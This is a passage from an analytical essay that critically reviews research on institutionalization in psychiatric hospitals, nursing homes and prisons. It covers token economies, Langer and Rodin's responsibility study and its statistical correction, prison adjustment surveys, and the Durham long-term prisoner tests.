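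Still, these doubts cannot entirely explain the large gap in discharges. Ordinary care probably kept many patients in hospital who could have left with better teaching. That is a serious criticism of the hospital, even if schizophrenia caused all the patients' symptoms. But only 3 of the 28 people originally in the social-learning program went on to live independently, and most of those who left went to places with some supervision. A patient who learns to wash to earn his breakfast has gained a useful habit. It is less clear that he would find something to do without a reward, and discharge figures don't measure this.

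Other hospitals combined tokens with drugs. *A Behavioral Program for the Treatment of Chronic Patients* (1979) describes a program that admitted 105 patients who had made little progress in a therapeutic community. Staff discharged 79 of them within nine months, 47 to their own homes or families. A year later, 62 had never been readmitted. These results are impressive for such patients, but the program had no comparison group, and over two-fifths of the patients who received ordinary care in Paul and Lentz's study were also eventually discharged.

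Another difficulty is that ratings of behavior, unlike discharge figures, can depend on who does the rating. *Treatment of Chronic Patients by Therapy Aides* describes a three-month trial on four wards, two of which got treatments that aides had designed to improve everyday skills. The investigators rated both the men and the women in the treatment group as significantly improved, but nursing staff saw improvement only in the men and no overall effect. The investigators may have seen what they hoped to see, or the nurses may have missed small changes in people they had known for years.

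Later trials give less reason for optimism. McMonagle and Sultana's Cochrane review of token economies (2000) found only three usable randomized trials, with a total of 110 participants. One small trial suggested an improvement in negative symptoms, but the reviewers could not tell whether it would last after the program. In England, Helen Killaspy and colleagues (2015) randomly chose half of 40 rehabilitation units and trained the staff there to involve patients in activities. A year later, patients in those units were no more active than patients in the others. The effect of encouragement in Wing and Freudenberg's workshop therefore does not show that a hospital can get the same effect by training its staff. The nurses in the workshop encouraged the men directly, while the English trial depended on staff making lasting changes to their own habits.

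### Choice and responsibility in a nursing home

Most nursing home residents do not have schizophrenia, so studies of them largely avoid the main rival explanation for apathy on psychiatric wards, although frailty and dementia could also explain residents' apathy. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that many residents were debilitated partly because they lived in "a virtually decision-free environment". They tested this with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home.

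The home's administrator called a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor, she told the residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could make choices about their daily lives, and each got a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them. Simply having a plant therefore can't explain any difference between the floors.

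Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor were doing better on questionnaires, nurses' ratings and behavior. Nurses' ratings had improved for 93% of them and for only 21% of residents on the second floor. Ten people from the fourth floor and only one from the second entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. This small contest is one of the few measures in this research that comes close to measuring initiative, since residents could easily have ignored it.

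Changes in happiness were more modest. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, gives these averages for the 45 residents who supplied usable answers:

| Floor | One week before the meeting | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (own responsibility) | 6.31 | 6.65 | +0.34 |
| Second (staff responsibility) | 5.99 | 5.84 | −0.15 |

The difference in change was about half a point, which was statistically significant, but nearly a third of it came from the decline on the second floor. The administrator's talk might have discouraged those residents, or they might have declined a little in any month. A group that heard neither message would have helped to separate these possibilities. Banziger and Roush later included a control group in a study at an Ohio home, which the World Database of Happiness describes in *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*. They gave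 one group responsibility for a bird feeder and told another that its happiness was the staff's responsibility. With only 40 residents in three groups, they could have detected only fairly large effects.

The happiness figures leave out about half of the Connecticut residents. If the frailest people were the least able to answer, the result applies mainly to residents who were still fairly well.

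Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors. They picked two floors with similar residents and used chance only to decide which floor would hear which message. This made it harder for neighbors to compare what they had been told, but it left only one floor in each group. In *Hotels and houseplants*, a critical article in *The Skeptic*, Hall points out that one floor might have had more sun, better staff or fitter residents. The floor that did better was the higher one, and its residents were already slightly happier before the meeting. Measuring everyone beforehand helps account for steady differences like these, but not for later changes, such as a stomach bug on one floor or a popular nurse starting work there in the same month.

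*A Social Interaction Program for Chronic Psychiatric Patients* (1978) describes a Brooklyn residence for people discharged from state hospitals. Residents on two floors got an enriched program, and those on the other four got very little. Seven months later, residents on all six floors had improved on measures of socialization. Anyone who had looked only at the two enriched floors would have credited the program with changes that happened without it, unless its benefits had spread through the building.

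### The correction to the death figures

Much of the study's fame comes from the deaths that followed. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 people on the responsibility floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. In a 1977 paper, Rodin and Langer reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. A z-score measures how far a result is from what chance would typically produce, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 600 tries.

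The calculation was wrong. According to a correction published a year later, which Hall quotes, the score dropped to 1.73 and the result needed "a more cautious interpretation". Chance alone produces a difference at least that large about once in 12 tries, and researchers usually require no more than one in 20. In a message to a mailing list for psychology teachers, the psychologist Green (2014) reported a more common test on the same deaths, which gave a chi-square of 2.84, below the usual threshold of 3.84. By Hall's count, other papers had cited the uncorrected paper more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

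Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the comparison floor as on the responsibility floor, but 20 deaths are too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. A standard 95% confidence interval for the comparison floor runs from slightly lower odds than on the responsibility floor to nearly seven times as high. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the residents' outcomes were independent, and people on the same floor share nurses and infections. The deaths are a reason to run a larger trial, but they are not good evidence that responsibility keeps people alive.

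### What happened when the visits stopped

Richard Schulz had published a similar experiment in 1976, but he assigned people individually at random, dividing 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups. Students visited three of the groups over about two months. Residents in the first group chose when visits took place and how long they lasted. Those in the second could not choose, but they knew in advance when a visitor was coming. Visitors to the third group turned up unannounced, and the fourth group had no visitors. By the end, residents who could control or predict the visits were more active and in better condition than the rest.

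After the study ended and the visits stopped, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later and found no lasting benefit. The two groups that had benefited had declined steeply, while the other two had stayed fairly stable.

Losing company cannot fully explain the decline, because the residents with unannounced visitors lost those visits too and did not decline in the same way. Perhaps residents who had got used to arranging or expecting visits felt the loss more. But the decline, though worrying, is far from certain, because each group started with only about ten people, and at that age a few serious illnesses can lower a small group's average.

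Rodin and Langer still found benefits at 18 months, which seems to conflict with this. One possible reason for the difference is that a resident can go on making choices and watering a plant after the researchers leave, but cannot go on arranging visits from students who no longer come. If so, a temporary program could leave some people worse off than no program, particularly if it gives them control over something that will soon end.

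### How help can make people dependent

The psychologist Margret Baltes, with Burgess and Stewart, studied what staff in ordinary nursing homes did immediately after a resident had done something alone or had let someone else do it. For their paper *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, four observers spent an hour each morning for 11 days recording the behavior of 48 residents and the six staff members who looked after them.

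In a similar project over 23 days, Baltes's group recorded 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents most often did things for themselves, while staff most often supported dependence, for example by taking over a task. Even after a resident had acted independently, staff were more likely to support dependence than independence.

This pattern could arise even if staff weren't discouraging independence in particular. Staff who mostly take over tasks will often do so whatever a resident has just done. Either way, a resident's effort seldom brings encouragement.

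In *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, a later study, Baltes and colleagues followed 40 residents for three 14-day periods, three months apart. Staff tended to respond when residents depended on help with self-care, but usually didn't when residents washed or dressed alone. Where residents have few visitors, needing help with dressing may be one of the surest ways to get company, so a resident who lets a nurse dress her may be acting quite sensibly.

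The patterns were similar for newer and longer-term residents, and the residents' behavior was highly stable over the six months. As with Wing's long-stay men, this is evidence against slow, cumulative harm, but residents could still have changed soon after arrival. Observation also cannot show how much the staff's habits mattered, since staff have good reason to help people who cannot manage alone.

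In *Induced disability in nursing home patients*, Avorn and Langer (1982) tested how help affected residents' performance on a task. They randomly assigned 72 residents, with an average age of 78, to three groups and measured how much of a simple jigsaw puzzle each resident could complete. One group then had four sessions with extensive help, another had four sessions with encouragement but very little help, and the third had no sessions. On a second test, the encouraged residents had improved, while the helped residents had got worse and completed less of the puzzle than those who had no sessions.

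The helped residents had seen more of the puzzle than the untrained group, so lack of practice cannot explain their result. They may have lost confidence, or learned to wait for someone to place the next piece. The statistical evidence is only moderate (P = 0.03 for the comparison with the untrained group), and doing a jigsaw puzzle is a small part of daily life. But this is one of the few experiments in which researchers caused a loss of ability instead of trying to relieve one, using the kind of well-meant help that residents get every morning.

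### Relief is not proof of cause

Langer and Rodin reasoned that if a lack of decisions had helped to debilitate residents, the damage might be reversible. That is a fair prediction, but if residents improved when given decisions to make, this would not prove that a lack of decisions had helped to cause their decline. Similarly, the success of Barton's remedies would not have confirmed his list of causes.

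*The Effect of Resocialization Techniques on Chronic Schizophrenic Patients* reports that patients in a program meant to make them more sociable became less mute and withdrawn, while a control group hardly changed. The disturbances of thought and emotion that the researchers considered fundamental to schizophrenia remained. These results fit the idea that the hospital had added muteness and withdrawal to an underlying illness, but the patients' delusions and hallucinations also eased, and Barton did not attribute those to the ward. If a social program can relieve symptoms that the hospital did not cause, then presumably the withdrawal it relieved need not have been caused by the hospital either.

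Making conditions worse is a more direct test of cause. The men in Wing and Freudenberg's study did less whenever encouragement stopped, and the residents who received help in Avorn and Langer's study did worse after only four sessions. These results support the claim that passive supervision and too much help can reduce what people do, at least for a while. Barton claimed that years of such treatment produce a disorder, which these results don't establish. Randomly assigning people to ten years on a bare ward to test this would be unethical. Prison systems have sometimes randomly assigned prisoners to different conditions, but for other reasons and usually for shorter periods.

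In a less drastic experiment, Wing and Freudenberg could have put newly admitted men with equally severe symptoms through the same 16 weeks. If the newcomers had worked steadily without encouragement, the long-stay men's need for encouragement would have looked more like an effect of the hospital. If the newcomers had also stopped working whenever the nurses stopped encouraging them, the illness would have been the better explanation.

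## Surveys of prisoners and the measurement of prison adjustment

Researchers could not imprison people as an experiment, so most of them gave questionnaires to prisoners at different points in their sentences and compared the answers. Clemmer had described prisonization at length but left no way to measure it. The sociologist Stanton Wheeler devised a measure for his survey of a Washington State reformatory, published in 1961. He gave 259 prisoners aged 16 to 30 a series of invented conflicts and asked whether they approved of what the main character had done.

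Leger (1978), in *Socialization Patterns and Social Roles*, explains that Wheeler used only conflicts on which the staff strongly agreed. A prisoner's answers therefore showed how far he sided with the staff. A later Danish survey included a similar story, in which a prisoner hides a friend's smuggled phone for a few days. A prisoner who approves is siding with his fellow prisoners against the staff.

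Wheeler counted low agreement with staff as a sign of prisonization, but this covers only part of what Clemmer meant by the term. A man could agree with staff that hiding a phone is wrong and still show other signs of prisonization that Clemmer described, such as eating hurriedly, wanting a quiet job and expecting the prison to provide for him.

### The U-shaped curve

Wheeler found that the longer the men had been inside, the more of them showed low agreement with staff, as Clemmer would have predicted. He then sorted the same answers by career phase: the first six months, the last six months, and the time in between. High agreement was more common in the first and last phases than in the middle one, which gave a U-shaped curve.

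Sorting prisoners by time served can give different results from sorting them by phase of sentence. For example, two men may each have served 18 months, but one will leave in three months and has started to side with staff again, while the other has four years left and has not. Sorting by phase separates them, but sorting by time served puts them in the same group, where their answers partly cancel out.

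Wheeler explained the curve by *anticipatory socialization*, in which people adopt the outlook of a group they expect to join. Newcomers still think much as they did outside, men in the middle of a sentence care most about other prisoners' opinions, and men about to leave start to think about employers and families. Troyer and Frease (1973) describe this as a cycle from prosocial attitudes to antisocial ones and back. But the share of men with low agreement kept rising in the last phase, so men close to release were more divided than newcomers, and many had not returned to their original attitudes.

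If Wheeler was right, some of the change Clemmer described wears off before a prisoner leaves. Wing found nearly the opposite in hospitals, where patients who had stayed longer had worse attitudes to discharge. This may be because most of Wheeler's men knew roughly when they would get out, while patients on a long-stay ward in 1962 had no discharge date.

### How strong the evidence for the curve is

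Leger repeated the survey in a medium-security prison in the American Midwest, where 364 of 410 prisoners filled in a questionnaire for two dollars each. He classed men as conforming if they were in roughly the third who agreed most with staff. In the first phase 33% conformed, compared with 25% in the middle phase and 35% in the last.

Leger called this strong support for Wheeler, but the evidence is weak. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about one time in three. Only 29 men were in the last phase, so the rise from 25% to 35% amounts to about three men. Leger also measured solidarity with other prisoners, isolation from them, identification with criminals and a preference for their company, none of which differed significantly between phases either. The results supported Clemmer no better, since the share conforming was 33% among men who had served up to six months,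 24% among those who had served seven to twelve, and 28% among those who had served longer.

Other attempts to find the U-shaped curve mostly failed. Robert Atchley and Patrick McCabe divided prison sentences into the same phases as Wheeler but did not find it. Charles Wellford found only a weak link between phase of sentence and prisonization among 120 men. Wheeler himself, working with Hugh Cline, did not find the curve in Scandinavian prisons.

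Even where the curve does appear, a deeper problem is that Wheeler questioned each man only once, so the men in the middle phase were different people from those in the first and last phases. They were also likely to have longer sentences. A man who serves one year spends six months in the first phase and six in the last, and never enters the middle phase, whereas a man who serves four years spends three of them in it.

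This difference can produce a perfect U without anyone changing his mind. Suppose a prison admits ten men a month with one-year sentences, half of whom always side with staff, and ten a month with four-year sentences, a fifth of whom always do. After a few years, a researcher would find this:

| | First six months | Middle | Last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men serving one year | 60 | 0 | 60 |
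| Men serving four years | 60 | 360 | 60 |
| Share who side with staff | 35% | 20% | 35% |

Men with long sentences may be more hostile to begin with, since they tend to have the worst records. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing only men with similar sentences, or by questioning the same men more than once.

Men close to release have the most reason to give answers that staff would like. Leger assured his respondents that nobody connected with the prison would see their questionnaires, but he had secretly coded the forms so that he could identify each man. Some men close to release may have suspected that their answers could be traced to them.

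### Garabedian's types of prisoner

Peter Garabedian (1963) asked whether the same curve held for different kinds of prisoner. He used four types that prison researchers had taken from prisoners' own slang, and put everyone he could not classify into a fifth:

- **Right guys** are loyal to other prisoners.
- **Outlaws** believe in every man for himself.
- **Politicians** manipulate people on both sides.
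- **Square johns** hold conventional views and tend to support the staff.

Garabedian found the U-shaped curve among the right guys and the square johns. Outlaws agreed with staff less and less, as in Clemmer's account, while politicians changed little. If these results are correct, an average for the whole prison describes few of its prisoners, and the right guys, the men most loyal to the prisoners' code, were among those who turned back toward conventional views before release.

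But Garabedian classified prisoners by the statements they agreed with, not by observing whether they behaved like outlaws or right guys. He gave each prisoner three statements per type and assigned him to the type whose statements he agreed with most. Many people who have never been in prison would agree with one of the outlaw statements, "It makes me sore to have people tell me what to do."

Leger tested Garabedian's statements by asking 13 officers to name men whom other prisoners knew as outlaws, right guys or wheeler-dealers (his prison's equivalent of politicians), then checking the names with two prisoners. The statements identified only 5 of the 19 outlaws and none of the 4 right guys. They identified 11 of the 15 wheeler-dealers, but they classified 156 of 269 prisoners as politicians, and labeling that many prisoners at random would have identified eight or nine. The three outlaw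 statements were also almost unrelated to one another.

Leger did not find most of Garabedian's patterns, but his groups were too small to refute them. Only one prisoner he classed as an "outlaw" and two he classed as "square johns" were near release. A stronger criticism is that Garabedian's types were mostly groups of prisoners who happened to agree with the same few statements.

### What prison takes away and what prisoners bring

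By the 1960s, sociologists had two main explanations for any increase in prisoners' hostility to staff during a sentence.

Gresham Sykes gave the classic version of the deprivation explanation in *The Society of Captives* (1958), a study of a maximum-security prison in New Jersey. He thought prisoners suffered from losing five things: liberty, goods and services, heterosexual relationships, autonomy and physical safety. They could not get these back, but they could make the losses easier to bear by sticking together. A man who shares his tobacco and does not inform on other prisoners makes their lives less miserable. In this explanation, the prisoners' code is a response to prison conditions, so people from different backgrounds should end up with similar attitudes.

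Thomas and Zingraff (1974), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Prisonization*, point out that early versions of this theory did not adequately explain why prisoners' culture should be so hostile to staff. Shared hardship gives prisoners a reason to cooperate, but they could in principle have coped by forming a union or befriending the officers.

John Irwin and Donald Cressey proposed the importation explanation in 1962. They argued that much of the supposed prison code was the code of professional thieves, who despised informers before they were imprisoned. They distinguished this thief culture from a "convict" culture, found among men who had spent much of their youth in institutions and wanted status and comforts in prison. A third group kept to conventional values and took little part in either culture.

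The convict culture makes it harder to separate attitudes that prisoners bring with them from attitudes that confinement produces. A man who learned to survive in a reform school at fourteen brings his attitudes to prison at twenty-five. In a prison survey they count as imported, although an earlier institution may have produced them.

Later writers extended importation theory beyond a prisoner's past. Thomas and Zingraff include contact with people outside during the sentence and what the prisoner expects after release. This makes the theory more realistic but less distinct from deprivation theory, because a long sentence can itself cut off visits and ruin a prisoner's prospects. Sobecki notes that researchers eventually combined both explanations in an integrated model.

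### Testing both explanations together

Thomas and Zingraff surveyed 267 boys in a Virginia juvenile institution in 1972. They measured prisonization by how much the boys agreed with ten hostile statements. To test the deprivation explanation, they asked the boys how powerless they felt inside the institution. To test the importation explanation, they asked how the boys expected life to go after release.

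Each link was measured by gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and compares pairs of boys who differ on both measures. The gamma between powerlessness inside and prisonization was 0.43, which means that the boy who felt more powerless was also the more prisonized in about 71% of such pairs. For poor expectations, the gamma was 0.23, or about 61% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. The first gamma hardly changed with expectations held constant (0.39), but the second fell to 0.16 with powerlessness inside held constant.

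Neither measure isolates the explanation it was meant to test, although the results appear to support both explanations, deprivation more strongly. All of the boys lived in the same institution under the same rules, so large differences in how powerless they felt may partly reflect what each had brought with him. The boys reported their expectations after they were locked up, so the institution could have lowered those expectations.

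Thomas also surveyed 276 adults in a maximum-security prison and found that their adaptation depended partly on social class, earlier involvement in crime, contact with people outside and expectations about release. Social class and earlier involvement in crime are better evidence for importation than the other two factors, because the prison could not have caused them.

A survey of many prisons can compare harsh regimes with mild ones, but selection complicates the comparison. Gruninger, who tested the two explanations across prisons in five countries, warns that courts and prison systems may send experienced offenders to the harsher prisons and naive first offenders to the lenient ones. The men in a harsh prison could then be hostile without the prison having made them so. Gruninger also notes that two earlier studies of several prisons reached opposite conclusions. One of them, which covered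 15 Scandinavian prisons, found that prisoners' responses depended on their relationships with people outside and that the pains of imprisonment had only temporary effects.

The same difficulty affects recent arguments about security levels. The trade publication Corrections1 describes a study that found no meaningful difference in misconduct between security levels, and concludes that deprivation alone does not drive behavior. Similar rates are poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. High-security prisons hold riskier people, which should raise misconduct, and staff watch them more closely, which prevents some incidents and uncovers others. These effects could cancel out and hide any harm from the stricter regime.

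Wright, in *Improving Correctional Classification Through a Study of the Placement of Inmates*, compared the two kinds of influence on 942 prisoners in ten New York prisons in 1983. He had six measures of how they were coping, from disciplinary reports and visits to the doctor to a questionnaire about their problems. He then calculated how much of the variation in each measure he could account for:

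| What Wright used to predict adjustment | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Background, stated needs and share of minimum sentence served | 4–7% |
| The same, plus a personality test that only about a third of the sample had usable results for | 9–19% |
| Conditions in the prison, including prisoners' own descriptions of them | 3–14% |

The ranges cover only the measures on which each set of predictors made a significant difference. Wright judged the individual and the prison about equally important. But the figures for prisons are probably too high, because some of them are based on prisoners' opinions. A prisoner who is angry and sleeping badly may well describe his guards as unfriendly whatever they are like.

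By itself, the share of the minimum sentence that a prisoner had served explained at most about 3% of the variation in any of the six measures, and less than 0.1% in discomfort, anger and poor sleep. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that prison steadily wears people down, at least if the damage shows up as distress. But Wright used a linear test, which can miss a U-shaped relationship.

In a later survey with similar results, Dhami, Ayton and Loewenstein (2007), in *Adaptation to Imprisonment*, asked 712 federal prisoners about their lives before prison and how they were adapting. Time served was directly related to taking part in programs, breaking rules, feeling hopeless and thinking about the need for control over one's life. Quality of life before prison was related to taking part in programs, breaking rules and happiness. The two combined to affect contact with family and friends.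 These effects were all small, and much of the difference between prisoners remained unexplained even with the study's other factors included.

Time served is also a rough measure of deprivation. Two people who have each served five years count as equally deprived, even if one has a job and weekly visits while the other spends most of the day in a cell. A survey that measures deprivation this crudely will tend to underestimate its effects. The small effects that Dhami and colleagues found are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of time served itself than against an effect of harsh conditions.

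### The main instruments

All of these results depend on what the researchers counted as adjustment. The most widely used measures cover different things, and none was designed to detect the apathy that Barton described.

| Instrument | What it asks | Score | Reliability | Dependence or lost initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler's conflicts | Whether the prisoner approves of a character's actions in invented conflicts | Agreement with staff | Staff agreed on the answers, but in Leger's analysis the items did not form a single group | Not covered |
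| Thomas and Zingraff's prisonization scale | Agreement with ten hostile statements | Sum, then low, medium or high | Each item correlated at least 0.35 with the total | Not covered, but separate scales ask about powerlessness |
| Prison Adjustment Questionnaire | Twenty questions about problems such as anger, poor sleep, fights and injury | 0 to 4 for each problem | 0.74 for conflict, 0.67 for distress, 0.50 for physical problems | Not covered |
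| Prison Preference Inventory | Choices between pairs of things a prison might offer | 0 to 14 for each of eight needs | Wright calls it "somewhat reliable" | At most a hint, from a preference for structure over freedom |
| Counts of rule-breaking | Nothing: staff write the reports | Number of reports, often by type | Depends on how strictly staff enforce the rules | A passive prisoner looks well adjusted |

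**Attitude scales.** Thomas and Zingraff required each item to correlate at least 0.35 with the scale total, which does little to ensure that a scale measures one thing. Because the total includes the item, the two will correlate even if the item is unrelated to the others. Ten unrelated items would each correlate about 0.32 with their sum, and four would each correlate 0.5. The actual correlations may have been much higher than the minimum.

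Attitude scales can count withdrawal as a good sign. On one of Leger's scales, prisoners reported whether they kept to themselves and had as little as possible to do with others. Those who did counted as less involved in prison society and therefore more conventional. A prisoner who was slowly giving up on other people would have scored as less and less prisonized.

Prisoners' attitudes also do not always match what they would like to do. In Danish prisons between 2007 and 2009, 53% of prisoners had a voluntary conversation of more than ten minutes with a guard once a month or less, yet 39% wanted more social contact with the guards. Some of them were presumably following a rule against mixing with guards that they would gladly have dropped.

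Wright wrote the Prison Adjustment Questionnaire because existing questionnaires covered too narrow a range of problems. He wanted to separate problems that prison had caused or worsened from those that people had always had. For each problem, the prisoner first says whether it is worse in prison or outside. A problem that is no worse in prison scores 0. Otherwise, the score depends on how often the problem happens, from 0 for never to 4 for several times a day.

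This is a sensible way to deal with importation, but it relies on memory. Someone twelve years into a sentence has to remember how well he slept in his twenties. The method also ignores benefits, because a man who sleeps far better in prison than he did before gets the same score of 0 as a man whose sleep hasn't changed.

Wright found that the questions fell into three groups: fights and arguments; anger, poor sleep and discomfort around people; and injury, illness, fear and being exploited. The reliability figures in the table are coefficient alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a group are related. Researchers often look for at least 0.7, and only the questions about fights and arguments reached it. The alpha of 0.50 for the third group is not surprising, since there is little reason to expect someone who is often ill to also be exploited.

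Warren, Hurt and colleagues (2004), in *Exploring prison adjustment among female inmates*, gave the questionnaire to 777 women in maximum security and found only two groups, distress and conflict. Time served helped predict conflict, as did hostility, a violent offense and being the victim of threats or assaults. The paper does not list time served among the predictors of distress, which were anxiety, having children, not belonging to a minority and having been in prison before. Long imprisonment may therefore be related to conflict but not to distress.

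Hans Toch built the Prison Preference Inventory from more than 900 interviews in which prisoners described their crises and how they had coped. He identified eight needs: privacy, safety, structure, support, emotional feedback, social stimulation, activity and freedom. In each of the inventory's 56 items, the prisoner chooses between two needs, for example between consistent guards and housing that keeps out noise. The inventory pairs each need twice with each of the other seven, so each need's score runs from 0 to 14.

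In Wright's sample, as in Toch's, prisoners cared most about support and least about freedom. "Freedom" here means having few restrictions and running one's own life inside prison. A newcomer could easily rank it below staying safe or getting help with a parole application, so this ranking is not evidence of institutionalization.

Forced choices also hide apathy, because they can show that a prisoner prefers structure to freedom but not how much he wants either. Every prisoner makes all 56 choices, so everyone's scores add up to 56, and someone who no longer wants anything gets the same total as someone who wants all eight things badly.

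Official records of rule-breaking don't depend on prisoners giving honest answers, but they do depend on which incidents guards decide to report. The commission that investigated the 1971 uprising at Attica found that race influenced disciplinary decisions. In Wright's data, which prison someone was in accounted for 8% of the variation in reports for aggressive behavior, such as threats and refusing orders. He thought this probably reflected how readily staff at each prison wrote people up.

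A clean disciplinary record is also ambiguous. Wright cites an argument by Vincent O'Leary and Daniel Glaser that people who hate prison and are determined never to return may have more trouble adjusting to it than those who have settled in, so prisoners who cause trouble could be less likely to reoffend after release. Earlier research had also found that prisoners serving life broke fewer rules than those with shorter sentences. They might have matured, decided to make the best of a place they could not leave, or stopped caring enough to argue, and any of these would result in few disciplinary reports.

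### How two measures can disagree

A hypothetical prisoner, Carl, shows how much the results can differ. Carl argued with everyone before prison and now argues with guards most days. In his first year, officers write him up 12 times for refusing orders and shouting. About one in twelve prisoners in Wright's sample had at least ten aggressive reports a year, so by that measure Carl is among the worst adjusted people in the prison.

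On the Prison Adjustment Questionnaire, Carl truthfully answers that he has about as many arguments in prison as he had outside. He therefore scores 0 for arguments, however often they happen. He rarely gets into physical fights, so his total for conflict is also 0, the best possible score.

Both results are correct, because the record measures how much trouble Carl causes and the questionnaire measures how much worse he thinks prison has made his problems. A cell block manager needs the record, while a researcher studying the effects of prison would prefer the questionnaire.

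Ten years later, Carl has stopped arguing. He sleeps well, has no disciplinary reports and is never angry. He also no longer answers his sister's letters, waits for an officer to tell him when to shower and has turned down a transfer to an open prison. He now appears perfectly adjusted on both measures, although Barton would have thought him seriously ill.

In Wright's sample, prisoners' questionnaire scores for conflict had no correlation with their number of reports for aggressive behavior (−0.004) and only a slight one with reports for assault (0.11). Visits to the doctor, which Wright had hoped would indicate stress, were unrelated to the distress that prisoners reported. Researchers studying the same prison could therefore reach different conclusions about who was coping badly, depending on whether they used disciplinary reports or the questionnaire.

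Velarde (2001) found that prisonization helped explain how background and prison conditions were related to rule-breaking, but not to distress. A prisoner can evidently adopt a hostile outlook and get into trouble for it without being especially miserable. Velarde concluded that distress and behavior together describe adjustment better than either does alone. This is good advice, but measuring both would not have helped anyone notice Carl in his eleventh year.

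### First-timers and newer surveys

If prison culture changes people, those new to it should change the most. Glenn Walters tested this in 2003 by comparing first-time prisoners with people who had been in prison before. He measured each group's criminal thinking and how strongly they identified with other criminals, shortly after they arrived and again some months later. Both increased among the first-time prisoners but not among the experienced ones.

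This result fits Clemmer's theory better than most of the surveys do, because Walters measured change in the same people. It also suggests that much of the change happens early, which would explain why surveys that include many experienced prisoners find so little effect of time served. But first-timers also differ from people with earlier sentences in other ways, such as age and criminal record, and if they started with lower scores, they had more room to rise. Criminal thinking is also very different from apathy, and a first-timer who has learned to justify stealing and to make useful friends may have gained initiative.

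*Predictors of misconduct between and within adults serving long-term sentences* (2026) follows people for much longer than earlier work, examining major and minor misconduct among 1,125 adults over 16 years. It draws on deprivation and importation theories and on research into how offending changes with age. As in the follow-ups of hospital patients, the effects of confinement are hard to separate from those of ageing. A man who enters at 25 may break fewer rules at 41 because of his confinement, his age or both. Misconduct is also a poor measure of passivity, even when tracked over 16 years.

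A new questionnaire, the Hope and Fulfilment Survey, comes closer to measuring what worried Barton and Wing. The Prison Reform Trust, a British charity, studied hope and meaning among people serving long sentences, and how institutionalization and decades of "dead time" disrupt both. Its program also developed and tested the survey, which it designed with long-term prisoners to measure both qualities reliably over time (Prison Reform Trust, *New report reveals why hope and meaning are vital*, 2025).

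Losing hope resembles the growing indifference to life outside that Wing described much more than fighting or siding with other prisoners does. But a woman with 18 years left to serve may score low on hope because prison has worn her down, or because she is right to expect little from the next decade. One way to tell would be to see whether her answers change when she gets a real chance of moving to an open prison.

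## Tests of prisoners before and after time inside

Wheeler's surveys and most later ones compared different prisoners at different points in their sentences. Psychologists in Britain, Canada and later the Netherlands tested the same prisoners more than once, so they could compare each man's results over time. California assigned some men to security levels by identification number, which dealt with selection bias in a different way.

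### British prisoners with long sentences

Around 1969, a team from Durham University tested 215 men in English prisons who were serving at least ten years or had no fixed release date. After an average of 19 months, the team retested 154 of them. *The cognitive effects of long term imprisonment* (Banister, 1978) reports in full how well the men could think, remember and react. *Personality and attitude changes associated with long-term imprisonment* (Heskin, 1974) covers the other half of the project.

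For the first comparison, Banister sorted 175 of the men into four groups that were similar in age but differed in how long they had spent in prison, counting earlier sentences.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Men outside prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| Average time in prison (years) | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 11.3 | – |
| Average IQ | 108.3 | 109.5 | 109.3 | 110.2 | 111.4 |
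| Reaction time on the hardest test (seconds) | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Score for assembling small parts by hand | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.3 | 74.8 | 72.1 |
| Share of the group not retested | 14% | 24% | 36% | 44% | – |

The tests showed no decline in intelligence with time inside, but Banister concluded, mainly from the reaction times, that long imprisonment slows people down. In the hardest test, a light came on to the left or right and the man had to push a lever the opposite way. Group 4 took significantly longer than group 1.

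The evidence for this slowing is poor. The men outside prison were slower than three of the four groups of prisoners. On the assembly task, group 3 did worst, but the men who had been inside longest did slightly better than those in group 1. Banister also made 222 comparisons, comparing each of the six pairs of groups on 37 scores. Chance alone should make about 11 significant at the usual 5% level. Banister found seven, and one of those was an improvement in memory. By the second round of testing, the trend in reaction times had disappeared, and all four groups averaged between 0.46 and 0.48 seconds.

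Banister first grouped the men by time served on their current sentence and found no consistent pattern, then regrouped them by total time in prison. This was sensible, since a man on his fourth sentence is not new to prison, but trying a second grouping made a chance finding more likely.

The retest is better evidence. The prisoners' IQ scores rose by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 2.7 points for the men outside. Most people do better on a test the second time, which probably explains much of the rise in both groups. But the prisoners gained about two points more, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.9. The extra gain was in verbal ability, which rose by 4.2 points in the prisoners and 0.8 in the men outside. The prisoners' reaction times did not worsen relative to those of the men outside.

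Those figures depend on the men outside being a fair comparison, and at first they were not. The team had recruited forestry workers, who were clumsier than the prisoners on tests of hand skill. Most of the clumsy workers had used power saws for long periods, and the vibration had probably damaged their fingers. If the team had not noticed this, prison might have appeared to improve hand skill. Banister dropped the saw users and replaced them with part-time soldiers from towns.

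The team's journal articles, published between 1973 and 1976, also covered hostility. Across groups, men who had spent longer in prison were more hostile, especially toward themselves. But Bolton and colleagues reported in 1976 that when the same men were retested, they had become less hostile over the 19 months. If both results are right, the difference between the groups probably did not come from men growing steadily more hostile in prison. Hostile men may instead wait longer for parole and return to prison sooner.

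### The men who dropped out

Of the 61 men the Durham team could not retest, 40 had left prison, 18 refused, two were in hospital and one had died. The losses were heaviest among the men who had spent the most time in prison, the group in which anyone would first look for damage.

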